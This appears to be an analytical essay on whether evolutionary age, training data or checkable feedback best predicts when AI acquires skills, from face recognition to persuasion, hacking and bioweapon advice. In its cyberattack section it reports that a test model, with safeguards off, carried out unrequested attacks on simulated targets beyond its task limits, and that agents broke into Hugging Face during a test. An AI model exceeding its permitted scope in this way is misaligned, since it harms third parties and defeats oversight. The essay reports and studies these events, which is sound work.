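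Speech recognition followed a similar course. In 2016, researchers at Microsoft reported that their program got 5.9% of the words wrong in recorded phone calls, the same as professional transcribers. IBM soon found that more careful transcribers got only 5.1% wrong, so Microsoft's announcement was premature. Microsoft's program reached 5.1% in 2017. The calls were American and fairly clear, and programs did worse with heavy accents and noisy rooms.

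Machines acquired both skills several years before fluent conversation. The data rule explains this, since companies had millions of photographs labeled with names and thousands of hours of transcribed speech. The feedback rule doesn't, because a machine could check its answers only against names and transcripts that people had supplied.

Evolution may also have helped by giving engineers something to copy. Brooks notes that image-recognition networks have a structure that Kunihiko Fukushima took from studies of cat and monkey brains. Engineers also processed the sound for speech programs beforehand to keep what human listeners need. The machines therefore started with part of what natural selection had produced, and a defender of Moravec could say that engineers had copied the hard part. If so, an old skill need not stay hard once someone has worked out how animals do it.

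Applied strictly, the data rule would also put written social skill before face recognition, which is the wrong order, because Facebook's collection was tiny next to the amount of conversation people had written down by 2014. Written social skill probably came later because conversation takes far more data to learn. A face program only has to decide whether two pictures match, but a reply to a worried stranger could be almost anything. In 2014 nobody knew how much text would be enough or had the computing power to use it. Data abundance is therefore a better guide to whether a machine can learn a skill than to when it will.

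### Mathematics came after conversation

Moravec would have expected machines to master mathematics well before conversation, because mathematics is only a few thousand years old. Computers were proving simple theorems by 1965, and in 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years. But McCune's program searched through formal rules in a narrow area, and it didn't lead to machines that could do mathematics in general.

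Language models could talk before they were good at mathematics. GPT-4 already matched people on most written tests of social understanding, but OpenAI reported that it scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a multiple-choice contest for American high-school students. A student who left every question blank would have scored 37.5, because the contest gives some credit for blank answers. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did not reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad until July 2025, when each solved five of the six problems. Machines started to contribute regularly to research mathematics at about the same time.

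This order counts against the age rule. It also counts against the feedback rule, at least as a prediction of which skill comes first, because a computer can check a formal proof but not a consoling letter. The data rule predicts the order correctly, since people have written far more about their quarrels than about algebraic geometry.

Feedback explains what happened next much better. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which started from an ordinary pretrained model and practised on problems with known answers. It was rewarded for correct answers and for setting them out in the required format. Its score on the AIME, a harder American contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. More records can't account for the improvement, because the model saw no worked solutions during this practice.

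Practice of this kind works only if a model sometimes succeeds. If its chance of solving a problem is p, then in n independent attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts is 1.6%, so it nearly always fails and has nothing to learn from. If its chance on each attempt is 10%, that figure rises to 81%. A model that has read a lot of mathematics can start at the higher rate, but one that writes symbols at random would almost never find a proof. This may be why learning mathematics by practice only worked once models had learned from text, even though automatic proof checking had existed for decades.

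Chess is simple enough for a program to learn without records of human games. A player typically has a few dozen legal moves, and even two players who move at random will sometimes reach checkmate. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game from the rules and 44 million games against itself, and within a day it was stronger than the best existing program.

Records can also serve as checks, because pretraining compares a model's prediction with the actual next word. This comparison measures how well the model imitates people, whereas a test of success, such as the result of a chess game, allows it to surpass them. That helps explain how models learned written social skill without such a test.

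Some mathematics is ideal for practice because a good answer is easy to recognise. Wei gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons with sides of length 1. Google's AlphaEvolve works on such problems by proposing solutions, measuring them and improving the best ones. Wei expects AI to solve any solvable problem that meets his five conditions within a few years. This prediction is hard to refute, because he could say that any problem still open had no solution. The prediction also doesn't cover choosing which problem to work on, because it can take years to find out whether a question was worth asking.

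### Walking, handling and the robot data gap

Researchers still give both explanations for clumsy robots. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) repeats the evolutionary one. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) attributes the clumsiness to training data, because models learn from fixed collections of text, images and video, whereas a body has to act continuously and can't start again after a mistake. Dexterity alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because it is both evolutionarily old and poorly recorded.

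Comparing two physical skills, walking and handling objects, is more informative. By Moravec's dates, walking on land is more than five times as old as the first primates, which had grasping hands. By the age rule, robots should have learned to handle objects before they learned to walk. But robots now compete in the high jump, while many still can't load a dishwasher.

Goldberg (2025) explains in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* that simulation works well for robots that walk, fly or do backflips, but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. A simulator can let a robot fall over thousands of times and score every attempt. When a robot holds a glass of water, an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether it drops the glass, and simulators get friction and the slight squashing of surfaces wrong. Simulators score both kinds of task quickly,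 but their scores for handling objects are often wrong.

Robots haven't fully mastered walking either. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes what Jim Fan of Nvidia calls the "blind gymnast" problem, in which a robot performs a practised routine perfectly until it meets an unexpected kerb or a small child. One company's engineers bought a lot of carpets after their robot walked on almost every surface except a very rough carpet, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*.

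For handling, Goldberg puts numbers on the shortage of records. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model, but the largest reported collection of robot data covered about one year. The first figure is about right for text alone. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are roughly 11 trillion words, and for someone who read 240 words a minute without ever sleeping:

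11,000,000,000,000 words / 240 words a minute / 525,600 minutes a year ≈ 87,000 years

Goldberg calculated that at the existing rate it would take 100,000 years to collect as much robot data. That rate is already out of date. Maniformer, a Chinese company founded in February 2026, claims to have collected more than a million hours of data, or about 114 years, according to ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*. It pays people about $12 per usable hour to do housework with robot-style grippers. In *Introducing Index*, the robot maker Figure claims its app processes 30 minutes of uploaded video every second. At that rate, it would process 1,800 years of video in a year. Nobody knows whether a robot needs 100,000 years of data, so we can't use the gap to predict when good robots will arrive.

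The content of the data matters more than its quantity. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking, folding laundry and otherwise using their hands. Robots have not learned a great deal from it, because it is very hard to recover even the exact movement of fingers from a flat picture.

Brooks uses two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden to show how much touch matters. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she takes about four times as long. She can see as well as before and can still feel the rest of her hand, but she fumbles, drops matches and has trouble turning one the right way round. This is only one person, but a robot that learns from film has even less information from touch than she did.

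Video is still useful where it shows most of what matters. Figure claims the 56% success rate for housework in unfamiliar homes after pretraining on its recordings of human behaviour. Market Business News reports that the rate was 9% without them, and the company says the other training conditions were the same. Chores such as folding towels need little sense of touch. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, explains that a robot folding a towel can see its own grip and needs to be accurate only to within a few centimetres. Figure also claims in *Project Go-Big* that its robots learned to find their way through cluttered spaces from human video alone, which is plausible because video shows the route.

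Robots may begin to record touch. In *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure says that sensors in its robot's hands let it pick out single pills and measure precise doses with a syringe. Such a robot could record the readings from these sensors as it works. But Figure is describing its own product, and Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a demonstration video may show the one success in a hundred attempts.

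Independent tests from late 2026 show how uneven the skill still is. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid. After five practice attempts at each task, every model always walked the robot to its goal without disturbing any packages, and most usually played a melody correctly on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts they got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, adds that separate software kept the robot balanced. When the models did move a box, they pressed it between the robot's palms without gripping it. Seven of the nine broke a dish that the researchers had told them was fragile.

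These models had little practice and no special training in handling things, so robots built for housework may do better. On RoboDojo, a benchmark for robot arms, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded 64.9% of the time, far more often than many specialised models, according to ChinaTalk. But scores on the benchmark partly reflect knowledge. When GPT-6 Astra briefly led the same rankings, Understanding Robots found that it did very well on tasks such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, but struggled with precise ones such as putting tubes in a rack. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes 18 real-world tasks as well as 42 simulated ones because simulation doesn't fully reproduce physical contact.

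Smell is another old skill with few records, and one study gives a small hint of what more records could do. In 2023, Brian Lee and colleagues trained a network on about 5,000 molecules whose smells people had described in words. For 53% of the new molecules they tested, the network's description was closer to a trained panel's average than the typical panellist's was. The network worked from chemical structures and couldn't detect smells in the air, so it had learned only the part of the skill that people had written down.

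### Running an organisation

Large organisations are only a few thousand years old, and Erdil thinks people are particularly bad at managing them. By the age rule, machines should be good at it early. The data and feedback rules predict the opposite, because many important decisions happen in unrecorded conversations, and their results may take years to appear and depend heavily on luck. Erdil himself expected a lack of data to be an especially severe problem in management, although he also expected AI to make managers much more productive.

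Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to turn these ideas into a forecast. He had language models score 19,000 job tasks on data abundance, tacit knowledge, how far the brain's methods are ahead of the machine's, and how much people differ in ability, which he used as a stand-in for evolutionary age. Management, science and engineering ranked among the occupations most exposed to automation, while maintenance, farming and construction ranked as the least exposed.

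Schaal's scores correlate fairly well with an earlier index (0.72), but that index also consists of estimates of what AI could do. Because his index combines age with data, it can't show which is the better guide. Management would be a good test if companies began training models on complete records of their own meetings, messages and results. If models then improved quickly, the shortage of records would be the more likely reason for their earlier failures, because the skill's evolutionary age would not have changed.

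## Which dangerous capabilities arrived first

Age, data abundance and checkable feedback also predict when dangerous capabilities should appear. The table applies these three rules to persuading people at scale, hacking computer systems, helping someone make a biological weapon, and causing physical harm with an autonomous robot. It separates biological advice from laboratory work because they take very different skills.

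| Capability | By age | By data | By feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Early | Early | Early |
| Persuasion | Late | Early | After cyberattack |
| Biological weapons, advice | Early | Early | After cyberattack |
| Biological weapons, laboratory work | Late | Late | Late |
| Physical harm by robots | Late | Late | Late |

All three rules predict that cyberattack would arrive early, because computers are less than a century old, programmers have published an enormous amount of code, and a machine can check immediately whether a break-in on a practice system has worked. All three also predict that physical harm would arrive late, for the same reasons that robots still struggle to load a dishwasher. Since the rules agree on both capabilities, neither can show which rule is best.

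Persuasion can test at least the age rule. Moravec placed social interaction among the hardest skills for machines, so by the age rule they should learn to change people's minds at about the time they learn to use their hands. By the data rule they should learn it early, because people have left so many speeches, advertisements and online arguments. By the feedback rule they should learn it after cyberattack, because the only way to find out whether an argument has worked is to ask the listener, who may not know.

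The science behind biological weapons is recent and well documented, so evolutionary age and training data both predict that models will learn to give advice about them early. But an experiment may take days or weeks to give a result, which makes practice slow. Laboratory work also requires manual skill, and people rarely write down exactly how an experienced technician moves.

Physical harm doesn't always require dexterity. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones that could attack without an operator, although it is unclear whether any did so. Robots can practise flying in simulation, so drones are consistent with the feedback rule. The last row of the table covers robots that could do a saboteur's manual work.

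"Arrived" is ambiguous too. It can mean that a model showed an ability in a test, that a developer declared that a model had crossed a threshold in the developer's safety rules, or that somebody suffered harm. These events can be years apart, and their order can vary.

### Persuasion against the public and against experts

In a post on October 25, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion" well before superhuman general intelligence. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, and Lee (2023) reported the forecast a week later in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. Altman gave no reason in the post, and research at the time did not support his forecast. IBM's debating system had fallen short of expert debaters in 2021, and a 2023 review of earlier experiments found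 AI no more persuasive than people on average.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people in the United States debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated for about ten minutes against another participant or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the person's age, gender, education, politics and similar details. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

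When GPT-4 had the personal details, the odds that people ended up closer to its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who had none. In comparisons between one debate of each kind, excluding ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. Without the details, the estimated increase in odds was only 22%, which chance could easily explain.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026), published in September, reports a calculation error. The difference between GPT-4 with and without the details is not statistically significant (P = 0.07), which weakens the apparent evidence that models persuade by tailoring their arguments to the individual. The safer conclusion is that GPT-4 did at least as well as ordinary people. The preprint, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), says that the study used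 a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 and recruited most of the participants by February 2024. A model already on sale when Altman made his forecast could therefore match ordinary people at persuasion.

Later work studied what makes a model more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a given position. The table shows how many points each change to the model added to the average shift in opinion, on a 100-point scale.

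| Change | Extra shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times the computing power in pretraining | 1.59 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, companies' own models | 0.63 |
| Details about the person | 0.43 |
| Training on 9,000 successful conversations | 0.26, possibly chance |

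The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. With this help, a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop shifted opinions by about 9 points instead of about 6, as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

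These results complicate the feedback rule. Copying successful conversations added almost nothing, but choosing replies by their predicted success helped, so feedback can improve persuasion beyond what a model learns from records. Success at persuasion can be checked, but each check took several minutes of a paid participant's time, which is slower and more expensive than checking the result of a chess game.

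In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI against much stronger opponents. Participants rated a British policy, discussed it by text with a person or a model for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026.

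Some of the human persuaders had come through a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 people. The 56 debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations.

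| Persuader | Shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

No individual did reliably better than the AI. Of the people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

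Altman's forecast therefore looks right for text conversations between strangers. But most of the AI's lead over the experts seems to come from speed. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it tied with the coached debaters. They attribute this to the number of facts a persuader can fit into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12.

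This partly fits Moravec's account, because recalling facts quickly is closer to the rote memorisation he put in the lowlands than to understanding people. The 2025 results also fit, since details about the person hardly helped. Models that tried deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens and draws out the other person's experiences, did worse than models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

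But speed doesn't fully explain the AI's advantage. Even the slowed AI moved opinions about twice as much as ordinary people did, and in Salvi and colleagues' debates GPT-4 wrote less than its human opponents. The number of facts doesn't fully explain the debaters' results either. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to each of their conversations, a 54% increase, which implies they went from about three claims to fewer than five. They tied with an AI that made more than twice as many, so they probably did something else well.

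In the final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. On average, participants gave 7 pence more than the control group after talking to a canvasser and 21 pence more after talking to Claude.

### Small or unknown effects outside experiments

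Most of the change in opinion did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. Because the effect fades, a conversation just before an election would matter more than one in the spring.

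Getting people to talk is also a problem. The participants were paid volunteers who gave a stranger their attention for a quarter of an hour, and few voters will do that for a campaign. Suppose a campaign persuades 2% of voters to have such a conversation. Even if it worked as well as in the experiment, the average shift across all voters would be:

2% × 12.9 points ≈ 0.26 points immediately

2% × 1.9 points ≈ 0.04 points some months later

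The 2% figure is hypothetical, and repeated conversations might have a larger combined effect. But the calculation shows why a model that beats debating champions might have little influence on an election.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite several reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. No one knows how many opinions these conversations change. In May 2024, OpenAI said that it had disrupted five covert influence operations that used its models, and that the models did not appear to have increased the operations' audiences much. Those operations mostly produced posts and comments, which are less persuasive than conversations. In the 2025 study, a conversation with a model shifted people's opinions 41% to 52% more than a short message written by the same model.

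Persuading someone with evidence is also different from manipulating them. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) defines manipulation as exploiting emotional or cognitive weaknesses to trick people into harmful choices. Google DeepMind tested models for this in nine studies with over 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India, using simulated investments and choices of dietary supplements. The models were least effective on health, and success in one area did not predict success in another. King warns that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour elsewhere.

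The two are hard to tell apart in practice. In the 2025 study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the 2026 study, false claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. A model could mislead many people with what looks to them like evidence.

### Who counts manipulation as a severe risk

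Developers and regulators disagree about whether persuasion should be classed as a dangerous capability alongside cyberattack and biological weapons. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing models for severe risks, rated persuasion on a scale from Low to Critical, as it did cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy.

Persuasion came first on that scale, although under the age rule it should have come last. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o Medium for persuasion and Low for everything else. It gave its first Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in September 2024 and its first for cybersecurity in February 2025. These ratings are weak evidence about difficulty, because Medium may not have been equally hard to reach in each category, but they do come from the same company using one framework.

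OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would stop assessing models for persuasion before release and rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people use them. Under the new framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that persuasion is measurable. Persuasion fits the last criterion less well, since opinions usually change gradually and can change back.

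Google, by contrast, introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), and its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists harmful manipulation as a misuse risk alongside cyberattack and weapons of mass destruction. King calls the threshold "exploratory". In the European Union, companies that follow the code of practice for advanced models must always assess the risks of harmful manipulation, cyberattack, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code is voluntary, as its chairs explain in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, but it offers a way to comply with legal obligations.

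Altman still worried about persuasion after OpenAI had stopped tracking it. In October 2025 he was more concerned about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. That spring, the flattering version of GPT-4o had shown how a model can influence its users without anyone intending it.

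### Cyberattack

Models have improved at hacking very quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that models could complete about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. During 2025 it tested the first model that could complete some expert-level tasks, which normally require more than ten years of experience. In May 2026, the institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that results on its cyber tasks were ahead of the earlier trend.

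OpenAI's classifications show a similar pattern. The company now calls a capability High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, as its first High model in cybersecurity, though only as a precaution. Less than seven months later, on September 1, it declared GPT-6 Astra its first Critical one. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests.

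The institute had tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported on September 28 that in 29.2% of runs the model, without being asked, completed an attack on simulated targets outside the limits of its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. These rates reflect a model's willingness to exceed its instructions as much as its skill, but a model without the skill could not have completed the attack.

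Harm from AI hacking is well documented. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude in a campaign of data theft and extortion against at least 17 organisations. That November it said a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty targets and had broken into a few. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

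### Biological advice and laboratory work

Models were also early to do well on written biology tests. In April 2025, Jasper Götting and colleagues published a test of practical virology problems on which OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. Expert virologists averaged about 22%, even though they answered questions chosen to suit their specialties.

Developers took precautions before anyone knew whether their models would help an attacker. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological and other weapons because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, also as a precaution. In June 2026, Anthropic said that without safeguards its Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons.

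That same summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Participants received no training in the techniques. A random half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

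Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit. The results are compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter of the rate without them or raising it to 2.6 times that rate.

The partial results are more favourable to the models. In the task of growing cells, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a borderline difference that might be due to chance. People with models also tended to get further through every task. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that having a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

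The benefit was much clearer in tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one programming task, their average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78. Novices with models did better on every test except one that required long written answers about virology, where they scored slightly lower.

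The data rule predicts this contrast, since text records what a scientist knows much better than what she does with her hands. But bad advice also hindered the participants, because the models often recommended the wrong materials on the task that depended most on planning. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Watching someone work at a laboratory bench evidently teaches a person quite a lot, because she can try the movement herself and feel what happens.

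The trial's biggest limitation is now its age. It used models from mid-2025, and 2026 models are much better at planning and give fewer wrong answers. A person using a 2026 model might do considerably better, but nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with one. Even with better advice, the person would still have to do the manual work.

### Comparing the predicted and observed orders

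The table puts the three meanings of "arrived" next to each other.

| Capability | Ability in tests | Developers' thresholds | Observed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Level with ordinary people by early 2024, ahead of experts by 2026 | OpenAI stopped tracking it in April 2025, and Google began that September | Influence operations by 2024, with little sign of effect |
| Cyberattack | First expert-level tasks in 2025 | High in February 2026, Critical in September 2026 | Extortion and espionage in 2025 |
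| Biological weapons, advice | Ahead of virologists on a written test by April 2025 | Precautionary safeguards from May 2025 | None publicly known |
| Biological weapons, laboratory work | No clear benefit to novices in mid-2025 | No separate threshold | None publicly known |
| Physical harm by robots | Not yet | No comparable threshold | Disputed, and only with drones |

The age rule wrongly predicted that persuasion would come late. By early 2024, models could change people's minds about as well as ordinary people could, while robots still can't do most housework. Even if written argument counts as a new skill, the rule doesn't explain this order, because folding towels is new too.

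Data abundance best fits the order in which the capabilities arrived. Machines acquired the three capabilities with plentiful written records early and have not yet acquired the two that depend on hands. But data abundance doesn't predict which of the three should come first.

The feedback rule predicts whether hacking or persuasion would arrive first, but whether it is right depends on whether models are compared with ordinary people or specialists. Most people have practised persuasion since childhood, but very few can break into a computer network, so a model needs far less skill to surpass an ordinary person at hacking. Against specialists, the dates are close. Models completed their first expert-level cyber tasks in 2025 and beat the debaters between October 2025 and May 2026. These dates don't show which capability came first, because completing some expert tasks is easier than beating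 nearly every expert.

Feedback seems to explain the pace better than evolutionary age does. The best version of GPT-4o from early 2025 moved opinions by nearly 12 points, and the newer models in the 2026 study moved them by about 13. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different control groups and instructions, but progress doesn't look rapid. In cybersecurity, models went from completing a tenth of the apprentice-level tasks to reaching OpenAI's Critical threshold in about two and a half years. Models also improved much faster at mathematics than at conversation once they could practise on problems with known answers.

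However, developers' priorities could produce the same pattern. Companies sell programming assistants and train their models hard on code, and a model that is good at finding faults in software is useful for attack or defence. No leading company says it trains its main models to change people's political opinions. The reward model in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study shows that training for persuasion is possible for anyone willing to pay for the conversations. Putting as much effort into persuasion as into programming would test how much the lack of a quick check matters, but such a test would be undesirable.

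Companies declared thresholds in yet another order, with biology first, cyberattack second and persuasion not at all. This order reflects the companies' frameworks rather than the difficulty of the skills. Anthropic and OpenAI acted on biology while the evidence that models could really help an attacker was still weak, which is reasonable when a mistake could kill a great many people. Persuasion had been the first category to rise above Low, but after April 2025 OpenAI no longer had a persuasion threshold to declare. A forecast of which threshold a company will declare next should therefore start with its framework before considering how hard the skill is.

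Judged by observed harm, cyberattack arrived first, but this may partly be because its harm is easier to see. A company often finds out that someone has broken into its network, and may have to report it. A voter who changes her mind after a long chat with a machine has no reason to tell anyone, and may never learn that she wasn't talking to a person.
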